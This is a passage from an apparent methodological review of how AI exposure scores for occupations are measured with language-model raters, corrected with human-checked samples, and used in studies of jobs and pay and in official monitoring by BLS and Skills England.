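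But the pay advantage had begun to shrink long before ChatGPT. It was about 2.7% larger in 2017–19 than in 2022. In the year-by-year results from the study's main rater, it hardly changed in 2023, then fell again from 2024. That timing fits the gradual spread of AI better than a sudden effect of ChatGPT's release, but other causes could have produced the same pattern. Agreement between all nine raters makes the decline more credible, but it is not evidence that AI caused it.

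The other application used counts of new online job advertisements by occupation and district. After 2022, advertisements for more exposed occupations fell by about 13% relative to less exposed ones. The estimate was again negative and significant with each of the nine raters' ratings. This series had also been changing before 2022, as more exposed occupations had a relatively high number of new advertisements in 2017–19 and lost most of that lead during the pandemic.

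Henseke and colleagues then allowed advertisements for remote-friendly occupations to follow their own path over time. The pooled estimate became positive, though not clearly different from zero. Ratings from seven raters produced significant positive estimates of up to 0.167. Ratings from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o produced slightly negative estimates of −0.015 and −0.008.

The table gives results in log units, where −0.020 means a fall of about 2%. The sampling and rater rows are calculated from the published standard errors and shares.

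| | Pay | New advertisements | New advertisements, allowing for remote work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled estimate | −0.020 | −0.137 | +0.094 |
| Pooled standard error | 0.007 | 0.033 | 0.069 |
| Standard error from sampling alone | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Standard error from raters alone | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.068 |
| Raters' share of the variance | 5% | 92% | 98% |
| Direction under the nine raters | 9 negative | 9 negative | 7 positive, 2 negative |

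For pay, the choice of rater accounts for about a twentieth of the uncertainty, because the nine estimates are close together and the sampling error is comparatively large. For advertisements, the choice of rater accounts for most of the uncertainty, because the data contain more than a million combinations of occupation, district and quarter, which makes the sampling error small. A high share does not necessarily make a finding fragile, since all nine estimates are negative before the adjustment for remote work, when the raters' share is already 92%.

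Adjusting for jobs' scope for remote work more than doubles the uncertainty from raters, because the analysis then relies on smaller differences, such as those between two kinds of office job, on which the raters agree less. A researcher who had used only one rater could have reported either a precisely estimated increase in job advertisements or no change, depending on the rater.

Part of the contrast between pay and advertisements probably comes from how the study calculates sampling error. For pay, it treats each of 89 occupations as an independent unit. For advertisements, it treats the same occupation in different districts as independent, although a national slump in demand for accountants would affect many districts at once. The calculation for advertisements therefore probably understates the sampling error and overstates the raters' share.

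Henseke and colleagues describe the pooled figure as a practical summary because their nine models are not a random sample of all possible raters. The formula also doesn't account for any bias the models share.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the best-known estimate. It uses monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software. In the November 2025 version, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% since late 2022, relative to the least exposed occupations. Older workers showed no comparable decline.

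The 16% comes from a comparison within firms, which removes any shock that affects all of a firm's employees equally. The estimated gap is 15 log points, which means the more exposed group fell by about 14% relative to the less exposed group or, equivalently, that the less exposed group ended up about 16% ahead.

The study's main exposure scores are GPT-4's labels from 2023, with an integration weight of 0.5. The study also uses Anthropic's records of Claude conversations to separate automation from augmentation. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where Claude users mostly handed tasks over, but not where they mostly worked on them with Claude. This is some evidence about how AI might be affecting jobs, but Anthropic collected the conversations after much of the decline had happened. Firms that had already cut junior staff could therefore have influenced which tasks people brought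 to Claude. This objection applies less to GPT-4's 2023 labels.

The November version still reported the decline after excluding technology firms, computer occupations or jobs that people can do remotely. The decline appeared in occupations with many graduates and in those with few. The exposure scores did not meaningfully predict young workers' employment in earlier years, including during the pandemic.

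The August 2026 update, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), has data through June 2026 and uses a simpler calculation to reach a new headline figure of 19%. Young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three, which leaves a 19% shortfall in the exposed occupations relative to the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The rise from 16% to 19% therefore reflects both the new method and changes in the labour market. Under the new method, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

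The update also shows how sensitive a result can be to occupation coding. About 30% of the workers' records have no job title, and the researchers now fill in many of the missing codes from the same worker's other records. They also improved the table that links ADP's occupation codes to the exposure scores. The 19% figure hardly depends on the filled-in codes, but the within-firm estimates depend on them more. With the same sample rules, the gap for the most exposed fifth fell from 11.7 log points in the first version (August 2025) to 5.3 in the update and is no longer statistically significant. The gap for the next fifth rose from 10.5 to 12.8. The newer data also cover almost another year, so the revised codes may not explain all of the change.

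**Other explanations.** Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths changes when they allow for other characteristics of occupations. The table covers workers aged 22 to 25 from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Allowing for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
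| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Controlling for education roughly halves the gap, and with all three controls the gap is not clearly different from zero. Young graduates may have struggled for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI most easily replaces the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, education could be part of how AI affects jobs, and controlling for it would remove some of AI's real effect. The researchers treat the estimates with and without the education control as a range.

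The decline also appears with five measures other than GPT-4's labels, including one based on Copilot conversations. With these measures, young workers' employment falls by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth. But most of them also give high scores to office work, so they may share errors. The five do not include Webb's patent-based score, which reversed the sign of the estimate in Ogut and Yin's analysis.

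The update used data going back to 2018 and also found differences before ChatGPT that the November version had played down. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. About 13 points of that loss had reversed the pandemic boom by November 2022. The other 17 points came later, so the end of the boom cannot easily explain them.

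### Replies to the payroll study

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, argue that conditions in AI-exposed occupations began to worsen too early for AI to be the main cause. In US unemployment insurance records, the risk of unemployment in these occupations began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. They also found a large effect of exposure after the release, but it disappeared when they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022.

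In the payroll study, by contrast, allowing for interest rates made almost no difference, but the two studies tested this differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a pre-2020 measure of each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and they acknowledge that it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. Frank and colleagues' adjustment could instead attribute some of AI's effect to interest rates, because rates and AI use rose during much of the same period. The payroll gap has continued to widen since rates began to fall, which makes interest rates a less likely explanation for the most recent decline.

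The unemployment records may also miss the change that the payroll study found. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left, and a graduate who never gets a first job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance. Frank and colleagues therefore examined LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. That gap also opened before ChatGPT's release, which is stronger evidence that something other than ChatGPT started the decline.

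In another objection, Lambert and Schindler attributed most of the decline in junior hiring to remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to the payroll data and got the opposite result. In 2025, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with a fall of 1.1 percentage points in the junior share of new hires, or 1.5 points after they adjusted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined "junior" by age, while Lambert and Schindler used a seniority label for each job. The studies also use different records, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the labels.

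Results for workers of all ages can miss a fall in employment among young workers. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) found that US occupations with high scores on Microsoft's Copilot measure gained jobs and pay overall between 2019 and 2024. This is compatible with the payroll study, in which total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of that study's sample, so even a large fall in their employment hardly affects the total.

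The decline is much smaller in national data, which is a more serious concern. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in ADP's payroll data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, where it was not clearly different from zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey, which may explain part of the difference.

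In professional, information and financial services, the gap between young workers in the most and least exposed jobs is similar in both sources, at 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. The sources differ most for education, health and public administration, where young workers in the most exposed jobs did 7.4 points worse in the payroll data but 24.5 points better in the survey.

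## Correcting estimates with human-checked samples

Pooling estimates from several raters, as Henseke and colleagues did, cannot remove an error that all the raters share, but labels from people can correct it if those people know the right answer. Two related methods, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, need people to check only a small random sample.

### Subtracting the average error

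Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combined a large set of machine labels with a small set of human ones, without assuming anything about the machine's errors. For job advertisements, the method has three steps:

1. A model labels all the advertisements.
2. People label a random sample of them, ideally without seeing the model's labels.
3. The analyst calculates the model's average error in the sample and subtracts it from the model's overall result.

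Suppose a model flags 38% of 100,000 advertisements as asking for AI skills, and people then audit 1,000 of them.

| | People flag | People do not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 270 | 120 | 390 |
| Model does not flag | 30 | 580 | 610 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

In the audit, the model flags 39% of advertisements and people flag 30%, so the model overcounts by 9 percentage points. The model flags 38% of all the advertisements, so the corrected share is 38 − 9, or 29%. This is slightly below the auditors' 30% because the audit happened to include a larger share of advertisements flagged by the model than the full set does.

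The standard error depends mainly on how often the model and the auditors disagree. The variance is

p(1 − p)/n + (b + c − (b − c)²)/m,

where p is the share the model flags among the n unaudited advertisements, m is the size of the audit, and b and c are the shares of the audit that only the model or only people flag. Here that is 0.38 × 0.62/99,000 + (0.12 + 0.03 − 0.09²)/1,000, which gives a standard error of about 1.2 points. The audit alone would have a standard error of 1.45 points. People would have to label about 1,455 advertisements to reach 1.2 points without the model, so its 100,000 labels save about 455 human ones.

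A poor model can make the estimate less precise. If 25% of the audit were flagged only by the model and 16% only by people, the average error would still be 9 points, but the standard error would be 2.0. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by adjusting how much the model counts:

corrected share = people's share in the audit + λ × (model's share overall − model's share in the audit).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method (30 + 38 − 39 = 29), while λ = 0 uses only the audit. In the main example, the best value is about 0.64, which gives a share of 29.4% and a standard error of about 1.1 points. For the poor model, the best λ is close to 0, so the standard error is about the same as for the audit alone.

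An older method corrects the measured share using the model's sensitivity (270/300, or 90%) and specificity (580/700, or 83%). Here it gives 28.6%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is larger than the error from using the human-checked sample alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than this method in large samples.

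Analysts can also gain precision by keeping the model's probabilities instead of converting them to yes/no labels. If a model gives an advertisement a 55% chance of asking for AI skills, the probability is wrong by 0.45 or 0.55, whereas a yes/no label is wrong by 0 or 1. Wang and Li (2026) compared probabilities with yes/no labels in *Beyond Hard Labels*, using three language models and three sets of texts. After correction with human labels, probabilities reduced the error of regression estimates by 3% to 21% with a method like prediction-powered inference, and by 1% to 4% with design-based supervised learning. Without human labels, probabilities did better in only five of nine comparisons.

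### From shares to estimated effects

Design-based supervised learning, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced, first trains a predictor on the audited texts. The predictor can combine several models' labels with other information, such as the employer's industry. Each unaudited advertisement keeps its predicted value, and each audited one gets

prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of being audited.

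In the example, each advertisement has a 1 in 100 chance of being audited, so each audited advertisement stands for 100. If the model's own labels are used as the predictions, the 120 false flags subtract 12,000 from the model's count of 38,000 and the 30 missed cases add 3,000. The result is 29,000, or 29%, as before.

The chance of being audited can vary between items, as long as the analyst sets it, and this helps with rare categories. If people check one in 20 flagged advertisements and one in 200 of the others, they see many more true cases than in a simple random sample of the same size, and the formula weights each error correctly.

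Both methods can also correct regressions, where one overall error rate is not enough. Suppose the model overcounts by 15 points in finance and by 3 in construction. Subtracting the average error from both would leave a false difference of 12 points between the industries. The audit therefore has to include advertisements from both industries, and the analyst has to know the outcome under study, such as the wage, for each audited advertisement.

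Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron (2026), in *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels*, developed a correction for cases where an analyst knows only the model's error rates, from a separate sample without wage data. They applied it to the link between wages and remote work. They simulate data with labels that are wrong at the measured rates, observe how far the errors shift the estimate, and remove that shift. They also cite earlier work in which error rates below 1% caused substantial bias. The correction assumes that labelling errors are almost unrelated to whatever else affects the outcome. It would fail if a model had learned from the news which occupations were losing jobs and rated them as more exposed because of it.

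### When an audit is valid

The audited texts must be a random sample, or a sample in which each text's chance of selection is known. If people check only the advertisements that the model labelled confidently, they will probably underestimate its error rate. The audited texts must also not have been used to develop the model or the prompt. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) makes this a condition of the method's validity, because a model tends to do better on texts that its developers used to improve it.

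An audit also goes out of date. Suppose the model flags 44% of advertisements the next year. Subtracting the old error of 9 points gives 35%, a rise of 6 points. But if the error has grown to 13 points because more employers now call themselves "AI-powered", the correct share is 31% and the rise is only 2 points. Changing the model can also change the error, so a new model needs a new audit. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) warn in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that companies may change their models without notice, so an office that uses a commercial model may not know when its old audit stops being valid.

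Even with a new audit each year, small changes are hard to detect. If each year's estimate has a standard error of 1.2 points, the difference between two years has a standard error of 1.7, so a rise of 2 points could be due to chance. Reducing each year's standard error to 0.5 would take about 6,300 audited advertisements a year. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning an audit and notes that analysts who treat model labels as correct will choose samples that are too small.

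### Reference labels for occupation codes

The remaining condition is that the human labels are correct. If auditors miss one in ten of the advertisements that ask for AI skills, the corrected share of 29% is about three points too low, and the standard error does not reflect this error.

Human labels are imperfect too, since trained coders often disagree about the last digits of an occupation code. But the classification's definitions and rules, along with more information about the job, can settle many disputes. An auditor who is unsure whether an advertised "Finance Hero" is a bookkeeper or an accountant can ask the employer what the person will do. An office can have two people code each audited advertisement and a third settle disagreements. It can then publish corrected figures only at a level of detail where coders mostly agree.

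The size of the audit also limits how detailed the corrected estimates can be. ISCO-08 has 436 occupations, so 1,000 audited advertisements provide about two per occupation on average. A sample of that size may be enough to correct the shares of the larger major groups, but not the share of a narrow occupation such as paralegals.

An analyst who needs only average exposure can correct it directly. Suppose the model's codes give all the advertisements an average exposure score of 0.48. In the audit, the average is 0.49 with the model's codes and 0.46 with the human ones, so the analyst subtracts the difference of 0.03 to get a corrected average of 0.45. This removes the effect of wrong occupation codes, but any errors in the exposure scores themselves remain.

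### No agreed truth for exposure

The same calculation works for exposure ratings, but the result estimates how a particular group of people would rate all the tasks. Suppose a model gives all O*NET tasks an average score of 0.45, and gives a random sample of 500 tasks an average of 0.46. If workers rate the sample at 0.50, the corrected average is 0.49. If AI specialists rate it at 0.30, the corrected average is 0.29. Both results could have small standard errors despite the gap between them, because each estimates a different group's average rating.

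Real groups can differ by more than this, as Polish workers and specialists did over welding in the ILO's survey. Hiring more auditors from either group would give a more precise estimate of that group's opinion, but it wouldn't show which group is right. The corrected score is useful for finding out what specialists think, but it shouldn't be described as exposure with the bias removed.

Timed trials could provide real reference labels because they directly test whether AI halves the time a task takes. A research team could draw 300 tasks at random from O*NET, turn each into a concrete assignment and give it to people who do that job. The team would randomly choose who may use AI, and judges would compare the results without knowing which ones involved AI. A language model would label all 18,796 tasks, and the trial results would replace the auditors' labels. If the model and the trials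 disagreed on a quarter of the tasks, the corrected share of exposed tasks would have a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points.

Trials also have errors, and a strict threshold can turn those errors into bias. Suppose AI reduces the time every task takes by exactly 45%, so no task meets the 50% threshold. If each trial's estimate has a standard error of 10 points, about 31% of the tasks will appear to meet it. Estimating the average time saved avoids this problem because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

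Trials also can't determine how much credit exposure scores should give to tasks that depend on software that doesn't exist yet, because nobody can time a worker using it. The quality of work is hard to judge for tasks such as counselling, and trial results would apply only to the AI systems tested. Surveys of workers are cheaper, but they provide reference labels for AI use, not exposure.

### Combining several imperfect labels

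Two methods from August 2026 are meant to correct estimates without any reference labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) uses at least three imperfect labels for each text, for example from three language models. If the models err independently, researchers can work out how often each one is wrong from the pattern of agreement among them. Three yes/no labels can form eight patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the true share of "yes" texts, and each model's rates of false flags and correct flags.

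The method then rescales each label:

(label − rate of false flags) / (rate of correct flags − rate of false flags).

For a model that flags 90% of true cases and 20% of the others, a flag becomes 1.14 and no flag becomes −0.29. These values average 1 over the true cases and 0 over the others, so they can replace the true label in a regression. Egami and Shin combine the rescaled labels from all the models so that small errors in the estimated rates affect the result less.

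The method's central assumption is conditional independence. One model's label must give no information about another's among texts that have the same true label, recorded features (such as length, language or difficulty) and values of the other variables in the analysis. The assumption can still hold if all the models do worse on long advertisements, as long as the analysis accounts for length.

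The assumption fails if the models share a mistake. Suppose 200 of 1,000 advertisements ask for AI skills and another 100 only mention an "AI-powered" company. Three models label every advertisement correctly except those 100, which they all flag as asking for AI skills. Because all three flag the same 300 advertisements, the method would estimate a share of 30% and no model errors, although the true share is 20%. Recording which advertisements say "AI-powered" would not help if the models flag all of them, because the labels then cannot separate the true cases from the false ones. With four or more models, Egami and Shin can test whether the patterns of labels fit the assumption, but the labels would still pass if the fourth model made the same mistake.

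Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) show in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without an assumption about shared errors, any true share from 0% to 100% could produce the same labels, however many models an analyst uses. Outside evidence on accuracy narrows the range. If a model flags 38% of advertisements, and human checks show that its sensitivity is at least 85% and its specificity at least 80%, the true share must be between 22.5% and 44.7%.

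### The split-sample correction

Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, correct a regression in which a model's score is the explanatory variable. They randomly split the texts into two halves and match each text in the first half with a similar one in the second. The model scores both. The estimated effect is then

covariance of the second score with the outcome / covariance of the second score with the first.

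Suppose the true effect is −5 and random noise makes up 20% of the variation in scores. An ordinary regression would give −4. The split-sample estimate would be close to −5 in a large sample, because the noise in one text's score is unrelated to the noise in the other's.

This requires errors to be independent across texts and to average zero among texts with the same content. A model that misreads one "AI-powered" slogan will probably misread the next, and the matching step tends to pair such advertisements. Canen and Enamorado simulated a similar failure with 20,000 documents and a true effect of −2. When the noise was high but independent across documents, the typical error of their estimate was 0.33. When all documents shared the same noise, it was 1.43, almost as large as the 1.50 without correction.

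For exposure ratings, the method therefore removes the least important part of the error. Henseke and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same model had a reliability of 0.89 to 0.96, so run-to-run noise would shrink an estimated effect by only about 4% to 11%. The method would not correct the model's consistent tendencies or any bias that all models share.

### Whether language models err independently

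The evidence mostly suggests that different models' errors are not independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared a sample of the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation comes from the human ratings, since one odd human rating makes every model appear wrong in the same direction. But the researchers also found shared errors on multiple-choice questions with known answers. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

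Kohli (2026) tested whether item difficulty explains such errors in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time on the main dataset, while independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Differences in difficulty explained only 7% of that gap, or 13.5% with finer difficulty groups. Egami and Shin can account for more than difficulty, but these results suggest that much of the dependence between models may remain.

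Shared training data is a likely cause. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests it as one reason the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Those figures overstate the problem, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once. None of these studies separates the effect of shared training data from the effects of similar designs or training methods.

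Running one model repeatedly is no substitute for using different models. In Zhang and Martinez (2026), *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, ten ratings from the same model on the main test set carried as much information as one or two independent ratings. A method that treated the ratings as independent underestimated the models' error rates in all 42 settings.

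Egami and Shin's method still did fairly well in a test on real data, where they did not know whether the assumption held. They used 1,412 online complaints in China to estimate how an accusation of wrongdoing affected whether officials reported the complaint to their superiors. The estimated effect was −1.04 using expert labels for all the complaints. Estimates using a single language model's labels ranged from −1.87 to −0.39, while combining three models gave −0.84. Over repeated samples, the method's 95% intervals contained the estimate from expert labels 86% of the time, compared with 98% for design-based supervised learning with 500 expert labels. Two of the three models were versions of GPT-4, so a more varied set might have done better.

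Egami and Shin recommend using models from different families, varying the prompts and adding human annotators, even if they aren't experts. For occupation coding, an analyst could combine a language model, an older text-matching program and a human coder. All three could still make the same errors when the text leaves out necessary information, such as company size.

When there is serious doubt that the models' errors are independent, Egami and Shin advise collecting at least a few reference labels. The audit calculation can then use the combined estimate from several models instead of the single model's labels, and it remains valid even if the models share errors. For exposure ratings, someone would first have to run the timed trials to get the reference labels.

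## Exposure indicators in official monitoring and policy

Public bodies already use exposure scores in career guidance, training plans and labour market reports, although nobody has yet checked the scores against timed trials. On 27 August 2026, for example, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published an AI exposure category for every detailed occupation in its job projections. The bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) introduced the categories as a way to compare occupations.

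### The BLS categories

BLS combined five outside measures. Three are theoretical estimates of what AI could do, and two use records of what people do with it. One of the theoretical measures comes from a study of company valuations by Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues, who had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate O*NET tasks with the rubric from *GPTs are GPTs*.

| Source | What it measures | Who or what did the rating | Year of AI data |
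|---|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | Links between ten AI applications and the abilities a job requires | Survey respondents | 2020 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Whether a language model could halve the time a task takes | People and GPT-4 | 2023 |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | The same | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 |
| Anthropic | Use of Claude for each task | Claude | 2025, with task ratings from 2023 |
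| Microsoft | Use of Copilot for each work activity | Three OpenAI models | Mostly 2024 |

BLS turned these measures into categories in four steps:

1. It converted each source's scores into percentile ranks. An occupation's rank is the share of occupations with a strictly lower score. *GPTs are GPTs* has six sets of scores, so BLS ranked each set and used the median of the six ranks.
2. It estimated missing ranks from the occupation's ranks in other sources and its major group. With 831 occupations and five sources, there should be 4,155 ranks, of which 211 were missing.
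3. It took the median of the three theoretical ranks and, separately, the median of the two usage ranks.
4. A clustering algorithm used these two medians to sort the occupations into four groups: low, moderate, high and very high.

Suppose an occupation has theoretical ranks of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.62, and usage ranks of 0.80 and 0.40. Its median theoretical rank is 0.70 and its median usage rank is 0.60, and the algorithm groups it with occupations that have similar pairs of medians.

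The "very high" group has 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, according to TechInformed. It includes both customer service representatives and web developers. BLS expects 141,800 fewer customer service representatives by 2035 as computers handle more conversations with customers, but it expects the number of web developers to grow about as fast as total employment. Someone choosing a career would learn little from the category without the projection.

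BLS warns that the categories are not forecasts and that a "low" category does not mean an occupation is safe from technological change. It also notes that the theoretical sources cover only AI available by mid-2023 and that the usage sources may over-represent early adopters. BLS adds that all five sources treat a job as a set of independent parts, so they don't account for bottlenecks, such as a task that must wait for another.

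The opposite projections for the two occupations show that BLS does not treat exposure as a forecast. They are weaker evidence that AI poses little threat to web developers' jobs. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the bureau explains that its projections assume technology will advance at its historical pace, and that it adjusts them for AI only where there is convincing evidence. BLS slides describe the bureau's methods as "not designed for extremely rapid structural change". Staff also use exposure estimates to choose which occupations to research first. If the estimates understate an occupation's exposure, staff may not study it closely, and its projection may continue past trends.

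### What the ranks hide

Ranking occupations is a sensible response to disagreement about exposure levels, because ranks use only the order of occupations. Ranks therefore cannot show exposure rising across the economy. If AI became able to do twice as much of every job, every occupation would stay in the same category. An occupation could even drop a category while its exposure rose, if exposure rose faster in other occupations. BLS states that the categories are relative, but a reader comparing two editions could easily overlook this.

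Ranking also exaggerates some small differences. Many occupations have an observed exposure of zero in Anthropic's data, so they share the lowest rank. If 250 of the 831 occupations scored zero, the next lowest would have a rank of 0.30, however little its workers used Claude. One task reaching Anthropic's minimum number of observations could therefore lift an occupation by 30 percentile points in that source. Its usage median, which is the average of two ranks, would rise by 15 points.

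The five sources are also less independent than they appear. Eisfeldt and colleagues used the same rubric as Eloundou and colleagues, and Anthropic's measure counts only tasks that GPT-4 labelled as exposed in 2023. Three of the five sources therefore depend on the rubric or on labels made with it. All five use O*NET, so a task missing from its lists is probably missing from all of them.

The rubric has even more influence on the theoretical median, because the median of three numbers lies between any two of them. If the two sources that use the rubric rank an occupation at 0.20 and 0.25, the median cannot exceed 0.25, even if Felten and colleagues rank it at 0.90. The median protects the result from one unusual source, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three share. BLS could measure the effect by leaving out one source at a time and publishing how many occupations change category.

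The categories are least certain for the 75 occupations with missing data, because BLS had to estimate nearly three of each occupation's five ranks, on average.

### Skills planning in Britain

Skills England, which plans training in England, uses exposure scores to describe how AI may affect different industries. The technical annex to its *Skills Needs Assessments* (2026) explains that the agency takes ratings from the ILO, which places occupations on a four-point scale of exposure. The ratings use ISCO codes, so the agency converts them to British codes. If several ISCO occupations correspond to one British occupation, the British occupation gets the highest of their ratings.

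This rule can only overstate exposure. Suppose a British occupation has 10,000 workers, of whom 1,000 do a highly exposed job and the rest do two jobs with low exposure. The rule gives all 10,000 the rating of the highly exposed job. An average weighted by the number of workers in each job would avoid this, although those numbers may not exist. Skills England publishes results based on *GPTs are GPTs* alongside the ILO ratings, including a version with human labels, so readers can see where the methods disagree.

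The agency also uses the UK Standard Skills Classification, which its developers built with the help of language models. The *UK Standard Skills Classification Development Report* (Bachelor, Cardenas Rubio and colleagues, 2026) says that rerunning a prompt on the same data can reveal inconsistencies. It calls the AI tools invaluable but not entirely reliable, and recommends that both people and AI check the output at every stage, which would also be good practice for exposure ratings.

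The classification includes scores for how important each skill is to an occupation. Skills England's analysts found limitations in an early version of these scores, which the developers have since improved. The analysts dropped every skill that scored below 50 and weighted the rest equally. Differences among the remaining scores therefore have no effect, but a small difference around the threshold, such as between 49 and 51, determines whether a skill gets full weight or none.

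Exposure scores also do not show whether employers will meet extra demand by hiring more people or by making existing staff more productive, which is the main question for planning. Skills England's annual skills report (2026) identifies digital occupations as the largest area of growth in its assessments, but AI is also changing them unusually fast, and the agency does not know which way employers will respond. Hiring would require more training places, while higher productivity might require fewer.

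Another Skills England rule could hide projected job losses, whether from AI or another cause. If a government department projects that a priority occupation will shrink by 2035, the agency records its growth as zero.

### International figures in national reports

National bodies often borrow exposure scores or headline figures. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* repeats an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that about 70% of British workers are in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or enhance, compared with about 60% in other advanced economies. Skills England also repeats the 70% figure and cites the OECD for the view that high exposure puts Britain in a good position to benefit. The OECD expects AI to add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade. Different organisations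 can therefore use exposure to support either optimism or alarm about AI.

Analysts in Denmark combined Felten and colleagues' American exposure scores with administrative records from Statistics Denmark. London's city government compared exposure across regions and found that London's workforce is the most exposed in the UK because so much of its work is knowledge-intensive (GLA Economics, 2026). It added that high exposure does not automatically mean job losses.

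The same few sets of ratings appear in many official publications. The American categories use both Felten and colleagues' index and the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*. The Danish analysis also uses the index, and Skills England's comparison also uses the *GPTs are GPTs* ratings. If two governments reach similar conclusions from the same ratings, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Choosing whom to help

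A government that wants to offer retraining to the most exposed fifth of workers needs only a ranking of workers by exposure. Raters agree more on rankings than on other parts of exposure scores. Henseke and colleagues used nine language models, and the median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.81.

Even with a correlation of 0.81, the two models would select many different people. If the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, a standard description of two related bell-shaped variables, the top fifths overlap by about 65%. Of the 200,000 workers each model selects, about 130,000 would be the same. If the government switched models, the other 70,000 or so places, more than a third of the total, would go to different people.

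The overlap depends on the correlation and the size of the group. At the lowest correlation among the nine models, 0.74, it would be about 60%, and at the highest, 0.92, it would be 78%. With a correlation of 0.81 and places for only the top 5% of workers, it would be about 51%, so narrow programmes are the most sensitive to the choice of rater.

A government could offer places first to the workers whom every model selects, then allocate the rest using other evidence, such as local vacancies or recent redundancies. This would make the selection more stable, but it would not correct a bias that all the models share, because they would all select the wrong people.

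### Counting exposed workers

Estimates of how many jobs are exposed are much less stable than rankings of which jobs are most exposed. Besides the IMF's 70%, *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) reports that about 94% of jobs had some exposure in 2023/24, but only 13% scored above 0.5. In a workforce of 30 million, 70%, 94% and 13% would amount to 21 million, 28.2 million and 3.9 million workers. Each figure could be correct under its own definition, so a minister could choose between very different figures.

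Even with a fixed definition of exposure, the number of workers counted as exposed depends on the threshold. The table assumes a workforce of 30 million whose exposure scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. The mean score is 0.42 for rater A and 0.46 for rater B.

| Threshold for "highly exposed" | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 11.5 million | 16.2 million |
| 0.50 | 6.4 million | 10.3 million |
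| 0.55 | 2.9 million | 5.5 million |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.45 adds about 5 million to the count of highly exposed workers on rater A's scores. Switching to rater B at a threshold of 0.50 adds about 4 million, and in both cases the jobs themselves are unchanged. A larger employment survey would not help, because almost none of the uncertainty comes from counting workers.

If a budget depends on such a count, the threshold should be based on the decision the count informs. For example, a ministry might find that a course pays for itself only if AI speeds up at least 40% of a worker's tasks. The ministry would have a reason to use 0.40, but it would still need to show how much the count varies between raters.

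### Following exposure over time

Governments also want to know whether exposure is rising. If an agency asked the newest language model each year to rate all tasks against the AI then available, both the rater and the technology would change, and the agency could not tell from the published series how much of any rise or fall came from each.

The solution is to have the old and new models rate the same tasks for the same year. If the agency used model A in 2026 and switches to model B in 2027, it also has model B rate the tasks for 2026, with the same rubric and the same description of that year's AI.

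| Rater | AI described in the prompt | Mean exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2026 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 2026 | 0.38 |
| Model B | 2027 | 0.42 |

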